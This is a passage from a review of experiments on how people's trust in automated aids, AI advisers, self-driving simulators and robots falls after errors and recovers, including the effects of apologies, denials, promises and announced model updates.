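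Severity also mattered when people worked with a physical robot. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, asked 54 people to solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot failed in one of three ways: it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it were holding a piece. Participants considered the freeze the least severe failure and trusted the robot more after it than after the other two. Some did not see the freeze as a failure, and one called it "processing time".

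Trust also depended on how severe the previous failure was. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that a severe failure damages trust more when it follows a mild one, because the mild one leads people to expect nothing worse. Their data do not establish this, since the two severities together had no significant effect beyond their separate effects (p = 0.19).

How severe an error seems depends partly on the user's experience outside the experiment. Sanchez also tested 20 young men who had operated real farm vehicles, and they double-checked the deer warnings more often than other young adults did. When the system had sometimes failed to warn but had never given a false warning, most other participants eventually stopped checking its warnings, while at least 70% of the farmers kept checking. Sanchez suggests that the farmers knew how expensive a real collision is, especially at harvest time, although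 the simulator's penalty for a collision was the same for everyone. He also suggests that farmers are used to machines that rarely err unless they are broken, so they took any error as a sign of permanent damage.

### Errors on tasks that look easy

An error can also lower trust more than its consequences warrant if the task looks easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*. Participants looked for targets on a screen with the help of an automated aid, which missed easy targets for some people and only difficult ones for others.

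People who had seen the aid fail on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult ones. This hurt their performance, because the difficult targets were where they needed help. They seem to have reasoned that an aid that fails at something easy will surely fail at something hard. That is a fair inference about another person, whose abilities are probably similar to one's own, but it is less reliable for a machine, which may fail at different things.

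The finding agrees with the contrast effect in Yang and colleagues' memory experiment, where a wrong recommendation tended to lower trust more if the participant had first been right. Some people who worked with Tabatabaei and colleagues' robot reasoned similarly. One considered the empty grip the worst failure because humans rarely make it, "like picking air instead of something concrete". This person considered misplacing a piece the least severe failure because people do that too.

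Users are also more likely to notice a machine's mistakes on easy tasks. An aid that fails only on hard cases may keep its users' trust because they can't tell that it was wrong. In Madhavan and colleagues' experiments, errors on easy tasks may have lowered trust more than errors on difficult ones partly because people noticed more of them.

### False alarms and misses

Warning systems can fail by sounding an alarm when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. Researchers disagree about which harms trust more. In Sanchez's experiment, people trusted the deer-warning system less if it missed deer than if it gave false alarms. Dixon and Wickens found in 2003 that operators of a simulated drone rated an aid as less reliable when it missed faults. But in a driving simulator, Gupta, Bisantz and Singh found lower trust when false alarms were common, though their "false alarms" were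 early warnings and their "misses" were late ones. Madhavan and colleagues found that the two kinds of error had similar effects.

Much of the disagreement may come from how much extra work each kind of error creates. Sanchez's participants had to hold down a key to look outside for deer, and meanwhile they couldn't do their other task, keeping a drifting square inside a box. When the system gave false alarms, they needed to look outside only after an alarm, and alarms took up about a quarter of the session. When it missed deer, they had to look during the silent periods, which made up the rest. In a system that sounds alarms most of the time, false alarms could be the greater burden.

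False alarms and misses also change behaviour differently. After false alarms, people checked the system more when it raised an alarm and less when it stayed silent, and after misses they did the reverse. A single figure for trust can't capture this, because someone may trust a system's alarms but not its silences, or the other way round. These adjustments took time; among younger adults who had seen only misses, about half an hour passed before most stopped checking the alarms.

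Such adjustments save effort, but they make people likely to miss errors of the opposite kind. Sanchez tested this by adding one error of the opposite kind after the ten similar ones. Only 17 of his 140 participants (12%) caught it, whereas they caught 54% of the other errors. For example, someone who had learned not to check while the system was silent did not look up when it failed to report a deer.

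### Repeated and varied errors

Users can learn to expect a mistake that a system keeps repeating, but if it makes a different mistake each time, they may conclude that it is unreliable in general. Tabatabaei and colleagues tested whether repeated and varied failures affect trust differently. Of their 54 participants, 18 saw a robot fail in the same way three times, and 36 saw it fail in three different ways.

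Trust averaged 6.66 on a seven-point scale after the first puzzle, which went well, and 5.69 after the first failure. It did not change significantly after the second and third failures, and it did not differ significantly between participants who saw the same type of failure repeated and those who saw different types. According to the paper's abstract, repeated failures of the same type led to smaller reductions in trust and perceived intelligence. Average trust did fall less in that group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Participants did rate the robot as less intelligent if its second failure differed from the first, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure. With 18 people in the smaller group, the study could have missed a modest effect on trust.

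The clearer result is that the first failure lowered trust by about one point and the next two lowered it very little further. Each later failure followed a puzzle without one, so trust may have recovered a little and then fallen again. But other experiments show a similar pattern. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021), people watched a recording of a simulated self-driving car approaching ten intersections. The car usually braked smoothly, but at some it braked hard and late. The first such lapse lowered average trust much more than later ones did.

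The levelling-off in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game also fits this pattern. Sanchez points out that in Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, trust began to rise during a long run of faults, perhaps because the operators had got used to a faulty pump. Models based on surprise also predict that later errors lower trust less, since a user who already expects errors learns little from another one.

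### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

A moderate loss of trust can be enough to make people stop using a system. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied this in five experiments. Participants chose whether a statistical algorithm or a human (themselves or another participant) would make forecasts, and were paid according to the forecasts' accuracy. Some experiments involved predicting business students' performance from their application data, and others involved ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Before choosing, participants watched the algorithm, the human, both or neither make forecasts.

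People who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even when they had just watched it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

Later studies cast doubt on how general this aversion is. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people advice on numerical estimates and forecasts, such as how popular a song would become. People gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made the professionals less accurate.

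Logg and colleagues' finding is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' because Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more likely to choose the algorithm when they hadn't seen it perform. People can start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it after seeing errors, so the term "algorithm aversion" is misleading if it suggests that people dislike algorithms from the start.

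Dietvorst and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the control group in the betting game, whose bets rose although the AI was wrong 30% of the time. Two differences may explain it. The bettors saw low confidence figures on most of the wrong answers, whereas a numerical forecast comes with no such warning and nearly always misses by some amount. The bettors also had no other source of answers, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could turn to a human.

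How much an error reduces use also depends on whether people must choose between the algorithm and their own judgment or can blend the two. Suppose a person thinks that an algorithm is right 62% of the time and that she is right 60% of the time. If one bad forecast lowers her estimate for the algorithm to 58% and she must choose one or the other, she will switch from always using it to never using it. If she could blend its forecasts with her own, the same four-point loss would change her answers only slightly. This may be why the timing of errors stopped mattering in *When Algorithms Err* once users had more control over the predictions. In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

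Lee and Moray found signs of such a threshold in 1994. As Sanchez describes it, most operators of the pasteurisation plant used the automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. When the two levels of trust were nearly equal, a small change in either could therefore lead an operator to switch the control on or off.

### Whether the fall is abrupt

The first noticeable error after a period of good performance often causes a distinct but usually moderate drop in average trust. Trust in Tabatabaei and colleagues' robot fell by about one point on a seven-point scale, and in the betting game five confident errors in a row lowered bets by 1.4 cents out of a possible 10. Such averages can hide sudden individual drops, as the discussion of the Markov model showed. If the drops come at different moments, the average can decline at a steady rate. For example, if five people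 start with a trust of 80 out of 100 and each loses 50 points at once, but after a different one of five errors, average trust falls by 10 points with each error.

| | Start | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 3 | Error 4 | Error 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ben | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Carla | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| David | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
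| Eva | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Average | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

The average falls by 10 points per error, although nobody's trust ever changed by 10 points. The averages would be exactly the same if all five people had lost 10 points after every error. The two cases differ only in how the individual scores are spread. After the second error, two of the people in the table are at 30 and three are still at 80, whereas with gradual losses all five would be at 60.

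If average trust falls by 20 points after an error, at least one person must have lost 20 points or more. A steep fall in average trust is therefore good evidence that some people's trust dropped suddenly.

Most of the experiments above report only group figures. Dhuliawala and colleagues show average bets, and Freel and colleagues measured trust only once per person. Liu and colleagues also plot averages, but their confidence intervals widened when the car braked badly. People's trust varied more after a lapse, as it would if some people lost a lot of trust and others hardly any. Liu and colleagues sorted 138 people by how their trust changed into a "confident" group of 102 and a "skeptical" group of 36. The skeptical group's trust started lower and fell faster, but the speed of the fall was one of the features used to form the groups, so some difference in speed was bound to appear.

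Sanchez counted how many people looked outside just before and just after each error. In most conditions the numbers changed little from one error to the next, and he concludes that checking increased gradually. The main exception was the first error after 30 minutes without any. Among the younger adults, in groups of ten, the number who checked the alarms rose by three after a false alarm and by five after a miss. In the groups that saw errors from early on, many people had been checking since the first minute, so fewer were left who could start checking after an error. As in the table above, each person either looks or doesn't, so a gradual rise in the number who check can come from individuals who change their behaviour suddenly at different times.

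For *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), Chung and Yang collected 100 trust ratings from each of 130 people, who used an automated detector to help them spot threats in drone images. The detector was right between 62% and 70% of the time, and people learned after every trial whether it had been right. Chung and Yang fitted the Beta model to each person's ratings and found the same three types as earlier studies: 91 people updated their trust steadily, 25 had low trust throughout, and 14 had trust that swung sharply. The paper includes one person's trust curve for each type.

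The model's predictions were typically off by about 6 points out of 100 for the 116 people in the first two groups, and by 24 for the other 14. If a person's trust had collapsed by 50 points and stayed down, a smooth curve would probably have missed by more than 6, so such collapses seem to have been rare among the 116. An error of 6 points is still consistent with small drops from which people soon recovered, like the 4 or 5 points that Yang and colleagues' participants lost after a wrong recommendation. Chung and Yang also re-estimated the model after every trial, so it could have adapted to some sudden changes.

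In the steady group, the average weight was 1.9 for a failure and 2.2 for a success, which suggests that these people did not weigh failures more heavily than successes. Among the people with low trust, the average was 6.5 for a failure and 0.4 for a success. But the detector failed on about a third of the trials, so nobody in this experiment saw it build a long record of good performance. A sudden fall in trust seems most likely when a failure follows such a record.

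## Whether trust returns when the system performs well again

Trust often returns within minutes of a visible error if the system then works well and the person keeps using it. The quickest recoveries have been seen in driving simulators. In one experiment, 31 people rode in a simulated self-driving car that could overtake other vehicles on a motorway. Halfway through the drive, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them, giving a warning, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. After a short period of manual driving, the automation took over again. The simulation paused after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres so everyone could rate their trust from 1 to 7.

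A second experiment, with 47 people and eight manoeuvres, followed nearly the same plan. It also included people who had learned in advance why the car might malfunction and had experienced a malfunction in practice.

| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after it | One manoeuvre later | End of drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction (16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
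| First experiment, no malfunction (15) | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment, malfunction (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, no malfunction (13) | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
| Second experiment, malfunction explained in advance (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Without an explanation, trust fell by about half a point after the malfunction, but it recovered almost fully by the next manoeuvre. The malfunction left no sign of lasting damage. From just before the malfunction to the end of the drive, trust rose by 0.30 and 0.36 points in these two groups, and by 0.39 and 0.24 points in the matching groups whose cars never malfunctioned. However, the groups were so small that a modest loss could have gone undetected. People who knew about malfunctions in advance lost almost no trust.

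Even here, trust did not always recover. In the first experiment, the car also asked the driver twice to take over. Trust dipped after the first request and came back. After the second, at the end of the drive, it fell and kept falling, from 5.99 to 5.50 in the malfunction group and from 5.72 to 5.02 in the other. Only one more stretch of automated driving followed, so trust may have had too little time to recover.

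Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, timed the recovery more closely. Their 40 drivers could watch videos while a simulated car drove itself along 33 km of motorway. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. Both swerves came early in the drive for half of the drivers and late for the other half. At 10 and 90 seconds after each swerve, the experimenters asked the drivers over an intercom how much they trusted the system "at the moment".

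In the early group, trust fell after the first swerve. Ten seconds after the second swerve ended, it was already significantly higher, and it kept rising until it had fully recovered. This is probably because the drivers learned little from the second swerve that they didn't know from the first. Ten seconds of normal driving can hardly explain the rise, since the car had just failed again. Ebinger and colleagues similarly suggest that trust falls at once because an unexpected failure contradicts the driver's mental model, or understanding of how the system works. They think trust returns more slowly because drivers need time to fit the failure into that understanding, but they did not measure what the drivers understood.

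Trust in AI advice can return quickly after an error. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases, each time before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, then recovered rapidly. Reliance fell only after an early error, and it also recovered.

### Slow and partial recovery

Other people remain wary for longer. In one experiment, 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. Their trust dropped immediately, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their ratings of individual answers recovered much faster than their trust in the model, and some still expressed distrust although the later answers were right. They had also seen one of three attempts to limit the damage, so the later correct answers were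 not the only thing that could have helped restore trust. The Beta model predicts a similar curve. In the earlier example, trust took 16 successes to recover fully, nearly as many as the 17 questions that followed the error here. In the betting game of Dhuliawala and colleagues, bets had still not returned to the control group's level after five confident errors and 45 ordinary questions.

*Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019) followed trust over seven drives in a single visit. The 122 students kept their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals while a simulated car drove itself. The car handled every hazard on six of the drives. On the fourth drive, it came to roadworks in its lane. It steered around the roadworks for some students, sounded a tone about six seconds ahead to hand over control to others, and did not react at all for the rest. When the car did not react, 62% of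 the students crashed, compared with 2% of those who got the tone.

Trust rose over the first three drives and fell after the fourth in both groups that had a problem. It then rose slowly, but stopped rising between the sixth and seventh drives. By then it was about as high as before the first drive, but lower than just before the problem.

The crashes do not seem to explain why recovery stalled. Nearly everyone who heard the tone avoided the roadworks, yet their trust over the last four drives did not differ significantly from that of the students whose car had failed outright. Mishler suggests that students did not know what caused the problem and worried that it could happen again. He also observes that they may not have noticed all the hazards the car avoided. If so, some of the car's successes may have done nothing for their trust.

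Part of the difference between Mishler's results and those of Ebinger and colleagues may come from the question. Ebinger and colleagues asked about trust at that moment. Mishler told students to rate the system as a whole, taking all the drives together. Suppose a student gives 6 points to each perfect drive and 3 to the failed one, and reports the average so far:

| After drive | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
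|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest drive alone | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of all drives so far | 6.00 | 5.25 | 5.40 | 5.50 | 5.57 |

The average recovers slowly, by less each time, and is still below 6 at the end, even though the student's opinion of the latest drive returned to normal after a single good one. Nobody has tested whether Mishler's students averaged this way, but if they did, his instructions would produce a slow and partial recovery.

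The number of trust ratings also matters. Mishler discusses two earlier experiments in which takeover requests did not reduce trust. In both, people went through three requests before rating their trust again, so they could have lost trust after the first request and regained it before the next rating. Mishler and Chen (2020), in *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving systems*, likewise point out that the usual comparison of trust before and after a session does not show how trust grows or declines during it.

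### An aid that improved while trust fell

The systems so far were good ones that failed briefly. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested what happens when a poor system gets better. They showed 98 people images of blue and orange squares, mixed 51 to 49, for 1.2 seconds each and asked which color was more common. Before each image, an automated aid recommended an answer. For 53 people, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, in steps of ten percentage points every 50 trials. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary, but they never found out whether an answer was right. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 every ten trials.

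Trust fell in both groups. Trust in the improving aid declined steadily and did not rise even over the last 50 trials, when the aid was right every time.

The participants must have missed many of the successes, because a strong bias against errors cannot explain this result. In the Beta model and in models based on surprise, a success never lowers trust, so trust has to rise over 50 successes in a row, however heavily a person weighs failures.

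People who judge an aid only by whether it agrees with them may see little sign that it has improved. Suppose a person is right on 70% of the images without help, and their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. If the aid's accuracy doubles from 50% to 100%, the share of images on which the two agree rises only from 50% to 70%. On the other 30%, the person is wrong but will think the aid is wrong if they trust their own judgment.

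Pareek et al. (2024) point out that better accuracy can restore trust only if users can detect it. Consistent with this, Rittenberg and colleagues also found that the more confident people were in their own answers, the more closely their trust followed the aid's reliability, perhaps because they felt able to tell when the aid was wrong.

Rittenberg and colleagues then tested 49 new people with an aid that started out 70% reliable, reached 100% in the fourth block of 50 trials and stayed there. This time trust rose until the fourth block and then levelled off. They conclude that people should start using such a system only when it is about 70% reliable.

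That threshold rests on a loose comparison. The new participants were in a separate experiment rather than randomly assigned to a group, and they used a perfect aid for three blocks instead of one. They also began with less trust than the people whose aid started at 50%, even though the new participants' aid was better. The 50% group may therefore have lost trust partly because it began with more trust than the aid's performance justified.

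If the trouble is that people can't see the improvement, showing them the right answers should help. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tried this with 80 people, who saw the correct answer after every trial. Trust still did not follow reliability. It stayed roughly level in both groups, and people who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, although their aid was getting worse and the other group's was getting better. (The gap may be less certain than it looks, because the analysis seems to count six blocks from one person as if they came from six people.)

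Trust no longer fell in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, and they suggest that feedback steadied it. But trust was just as steady in the experiment by Holland and colleagues, who gave no feedback. Both experiments used paid online workers, while most of Rittenberg and colleagues' participants came from a university's pool of psychology volunteers, so the steadier ratings may have more to do with who took part than with feedback.

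Outcome feedback was therefore not enough to make trust rise with reliability, possibly because the improvement was so gradual. A step from 60% to 70% means 15 errors in 50 trials instead of 20. A person who isn't counting could easily miss that change, which is much less noticeable than a car that stops swerving.

### When behaviour recovers and ratings do not

In Rittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, people answered more accurately as the aid improved, even though their trust in it fell. They must have followed its advice at least some of the time, perhaps when they were unsure, although their trust ratings alone would suggest that they had given up on it.

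Holland and colleagues measured people's use of the aid directly, as the share of disagreements in which they switched to its answer. This share rose with the improving aid and fell with the worsening one. The two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant on its own, so the evidence that people returned to an improving aid is weak.

Switching can also increase without any change in the person's attitude. For example, a person might be sure of the answer, and right, on 40 images out of 100 and guess on the other 60. They always take the aid's advice when they guess and never when they are sure.

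| | Aid right half of the time | Aid always right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements when the person is sure | 20 | 0 |
| Disagreements when the person has guessed | 30 | 30 |
| Share of disagreements in which the person switches | 60% | 100% |

This person's switching rises from 60% to 100%, even though they treat the aid the same way throughout, because a better aid contradicts them less often when they know the answer. This effect could account for some of the apparent recovery in behaviour.

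In the driving study, behaviour also recovered at least as fast as trust. Ebinger and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to record how much drivers watched the road instead of their videos. Drivers looked up more when the car began to swerve and went back to their videos just as promptly when the swerving stopped, but their trust took longer to return than it had to fall. Ebinger and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether trust and behaviour really followed different courses. They also averaged gaze over whole minutes, which is too coarse to show a difference of a few seconds. In Kahr and colleagues' study, participants similarly trusted the algorithm less after a late error but did not rely on it significantly less.

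The bets in Dhuliawala and colleagues' game are an exception, because they measure behaviour and stayed low. But each bet put money at risk, and a driver who turns back to a video has no such reminder of the consequences of another error.

### The record before the error

Kahr and colleagues attribute the milder effect of late errors to the trust people build up while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of an occasional error. They also report that trust recovers faster after a late error. In the Beta model, by contrast, a longer record does not speed up recovery.

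The two can be reconciled, because an experiment can only detect losses of trust above a certain size. In the earlier example, a failure lowered trust from 0.80 to 0.57 after a short record, but only to 0.77 after one ten times as long. Suppose a researcher cannot detect a loss of 0.05 or less. The person with the short record needs ten successes to return to 0.75, where the researcher stops seeing a loss. The researcher would see no loss in the person with the long record and might describe that recovery as immediate, although both people need the same number of successes to recover fully.

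A good record before an error does not guarantee that trust will recover, and trust can recover fully even when that record is short. Mishler's students had seen three perfect drives before the roadworks, but their trust did not return to its earlier level. In Ebinger and colleagues' early group, the first swerve came after little more than four kilometres, yet trust recovered fully. These drivers had already completed two drives, but they had been told that each drive used a different version of the automation. A longer record also did not reduce the loss of trust after the first swerve, which averaged 31% when the swerve came early and 35% when it came late, a difference that was not significant.

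The effect of an aid's record is clearer when the aid has never performed well. In Rittenberg and colleagues' study, the improving aid was right only half of the time in the first 50 trials, which is no better than guessing on a question with two answers. Its users therefore had no earlier trust to recover. They would have had to build trust from nothing, which is different from getting over one failure in a system that has mostly worked.

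### What people gain by going back

People may also return to a system sooner if they have something to gain from it. In the first simulator experiment, participants could play Tetris while the car drove itself and win a prize for a high score, and Ebinger and colleagues' drivers could watch videos. Anyone who refused to go back to the automation gave these up. Mishler's students had nothing else to do and had to keep their hands on the wheel, so the automation saved them very little effort. In the colour task, answering took a second or two with or without the aid.

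The pattern fits the idea that trust recovers best when the task is hard to do oneself, but this is only a hint because the experiments differ in many other ways. None of them varied that difficulty while keeping the error the same. Difficulty could also bring people back to a system without restoring their trust, as with the operators who left a simulated plant to unreliable automation because they could not manage it by hand.

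Good performance may matter less over longer periods. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* examines logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. The system's results alone did not secure their trust. In the experiments above, no session lasted more than two hours, and none of the experiments brought people back on another day to see how much trust remained.

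### When people stop using the system

In nearly all of these experiments, participants kept seeing what the system did after it failed. Kahr and colleagues showed participants the algorithm's advice on every case, and Rittenberg and colleagues' aid showed its recommendation before every image. Outside the laboratory, people can stop using a system after it makes an error. They then see none of its later successes, so their trust may not recover.

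In the Beta model, one failure can make a person stop using a system permanently. Suppose a person with trust of 0.80 is right 60% of the time without help, and uses the system only while they trust it more than themselves. With the earlier weights, one failure lowers their trust to 0.57, so they stop. Two successes would raise it to 0.625, enough for them to resume, but they don't see those successes because they no longer use the system.

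This can happen even to someone who weighs successes and failures equally. Suppose a new user's trust is also 0.80 but is held loosely, with starting values of a = 1.6 and b = 0.4. If each success or failure counts as 1, a single failure lowers their trust to 1.6 ÷ 3, or 0.53. When the system is right 80% of the time, one in five such users will see it fail on the first try, and those users will go back to being right 60% of the time.

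*Trusting* (2024) analyzes the same problem mathematically for trust in institutions. It derives the probability that a person who learns from experience and always chooses what looks best at the time will at some point stop placing trust. A person who thought further ahead would still try the system occasionally, because a trial can reveal that it is better than they believe.

The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, which ran the colour experiments, offers a version of this idea as a theory of why trust never recovered in them. People may have learned early on that the aid wasn't worth considering and then stopped checking how well it did. This can be only part of the explanation, because people's accuracy rose as the aid improved, so they cannot have ignored it completely. They may have followed its advice when unsure without considering whether it had become more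 reliable.

There is some evidence that wary people use automation less. Ebinger and colleagues' drivers also completed a drive in heavy rain, in which the car drifted slightly and part of their pay seemed to be at stake. They trusted the automation less than on a calm, sunny drive (3.8 points compared with 5.7) and took manual control more often (3.3 times compared with 1.3). But they always went back to the car and could watch how it behaved. No experiment described here let some people abandon a system after an error, made others continue, and then compared their trust. It is therefore a plausible inference, not a tested finding, that disuse prevents recovery. If it is right, these experiments make recovery look more common than it is among people who are free to stop using a system.

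The effect should also depend on whether people who don't rely on a system can still see how well it performs. A driver who ignores a navigation app but leaves it running can still notice that its route would have avoided a traffic jam. People who have stopped using a chatbot can learn that it has improved only from other sources, such as a colleague or an announcement by its developer.

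## Whether apologies, explanations and announced updates repair trust

Users can regain more trust when a system's improvement is announced than when they only see it perform better. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), people worked with an AI that did well, then badly, then well again. Those who read that its model had changed ended up trusting it more than they had at the start, while those who saw the same recovery without any message regained only part of their trust.

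The message about the model is a form of trust repair, as are apologies, denials, promises and explanations. Each should change something different in the user's mind.

### What each message should change

An apology expresses regret, which may make the user feel better about the system but gives no information about the next answer. A promise concerns future behaviour, a denial moves the blame elsewhere, and an explanation gives a cause. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes examples for a robot that made a wrong delivery. The short explanation was "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery", and the denial included "The problem was with the room info given to me". An announced update implies that the error came from software no longer in use.

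The Beta model helps separate these effects. In the earlier example, one failure lowered trust from 0.80 to 0.57. If a denial persuades the user that the failure was not evidence about the system, trust returns to 0.80 but no higher. An update makes the whole record less relevant, including the successes, so the user may expect the new version to be better than the old one ever was. An explanation may leave the failure in the record but limit its relevance to certain cases, such as rooms with similar numbers. An apology does not change the record unless the user takes it as a sign that the system will perform better.

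Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, treat trust repair as a form of persuasion. A message with real information about the error can change the mind of someone who has the time and motivation to think it through. They predict that this repair will last and grow stronger with repetition. An apology or a bare denial contains little to think about, so its effect should be brief and weaken each time. These predictions come from research on persuasion, and few experiments on trust repair have run long enough to test them.

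Real messages often combine several ways of repairing trust. In its long explanation, the delivery robot said that a smudge on its cameras had caused the mistake, that an employee had cleaned the lens, and that the mistake wouldn't happen again. If trust rises after such a message, the stated cause, the fix or the promise could be responsible.

Some philosophers doubt that a machine can apologise. In *Chatbot Apologies*, Buccella, D'Cruz and Magnus (2024) argue that chatbots produce text in the form of an apology but are not agents that could express remorse or take responsibility. Their argument leaves open whether the text affects trust. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 people to compare chatbot apologies, and they generally preferred those that explained the mistake, but had no clear preference after hallucinations.

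### Different messages after the same errors

Half of the 300 participants in Pareek and colleagues' study judged shapes and half judged animals. Some images were familiar, such as circles or cats, and others were unfamiliar, such as shapes invented for the experiment or a markhor, a kind of wild goat. The AI named each image, and participants said whether they thought the name was right. They were never told whether it was. On familiar images they could usually tell for themselves, judging the AI's answer correctly 99.7% of the time for shapes and 90.4% for animals. On unfamiliar images they were right about half of the time.

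The experiment had three phases of ten images each. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Just before the third phase, participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise, a notice of a model update, or no message, with 30 people per task in each of these five groups. All four messages began by acknowledging that trust had suffered and ended by expressing hope of regaining it. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each phase.

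When the AI did badly, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. The table compares the other groups' trust after the third phase with that of the group that saw no message. Its figures come from the group differences Pareek and colleagues report, which are adjusted for people's earlier trust in the AI and their general trust in automation.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
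|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update raised trust by about as much as the bad phase had lowered it. People also regained some trust when they saw the AI do better, so trust ended up higher than after the first phase, even though the AI was no more accurate than it was then.

The apology came second and did significantly better than the denial, but Pareek and colleagues report no significant advantage over saying nothing. With 30 people in each group, an effect of 0.3 points is hard to distinguish from chance. The promise made practically no difference in either task.

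Participants' comments suggest why the update notice worked. Several assumed that a new model would be more accurate, and one said they no longer suspected the AI of giving wrong answers on purpose. Pareek and colleagues think the notice also implied a cause for the errors, such as a faulty algorithm or bad training data. The promise gave no such reason to expect improvement, and one participant distrusted it because they "assumed it was doing its best already". Participants had just seen the AI misname ordinary shapes, so its denial looked like deception.

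The announcement, like every other message, came just before a real improvement. Pareek and colleagues did not test an AI that announces an update and then performs as badly as before. For some participants, the update restored trust only in combination with better answers.

### Errors on familiar images and trust in unfamiliar ones

Participants used the AI's answers on familiar images to judge whether to trust it on unfamiliar ones. The odds that they accepted its name for an unfamiliar image were about 1.6 times as high if it had just named a familiar image correctly as when it had just named one incorrectly. At that ratio, someone who accepted half of the names after a mistake would accept about 62% after a correct answer.

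Part of this effect may have built up gradually. Most of the AI's mistakes came in the second phase, when participants trusted it less in general. The analysis included only the familiar image immediately before, so it cannot separate a reaction to that image from a response to the whole phase. Several participants did say they went by the previous familiar image.

This method makes sense if an AI that is more accurate on familiar images is also more accurate on unfamiliar ones. It fails if an AI is good at recognising cats and bad at recognising markhors, or the reverse. Madhavan and colleagues found this risk with easy and difficult targets. Even in this experiment, the method did not help people much, as participants' judgements were right only half of the time. If the AI was as accurate on unfamiliar images as overall, it named about 60% of them correctly, so participants would have done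 better by accepting every name. They adjusted how often they relied on the AI but did not manage to rely on it in the right cases.

### Repairs after repeated errors

The update in Pareek and colleagues' experiment had to repair trust only once. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes and tried to repair trust after each one. They compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and none fully restored trust. In the University of Michigan's account of the study, Robert says there may be a limit to how often trust can recover. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before trying to repair trust.

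Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, point out that trust may have had too little time to recover between mistakes. Incomplete recovery may also have been the right response. People who have watched a robot fail three times have good reason to trust it less than before the first failure, however well it apologises.

Promises carry an extra risk, because another error breaks them. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which trust fell further when a robot promised to do better and failed again than when it had not responded to its first failure. In the Beta model, the second failure should reduce trust less than the first. But the model leaves out that a broken promise gives the user evidence about whether the robot keeps its promises, as well as about its work.

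Apologies also seem to repair some parts of trust better than others. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks inspired by construction sites. The robot fetched foam blocks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. It succeeded once and failed once at each. After each failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust out of 100.

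| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching blocks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

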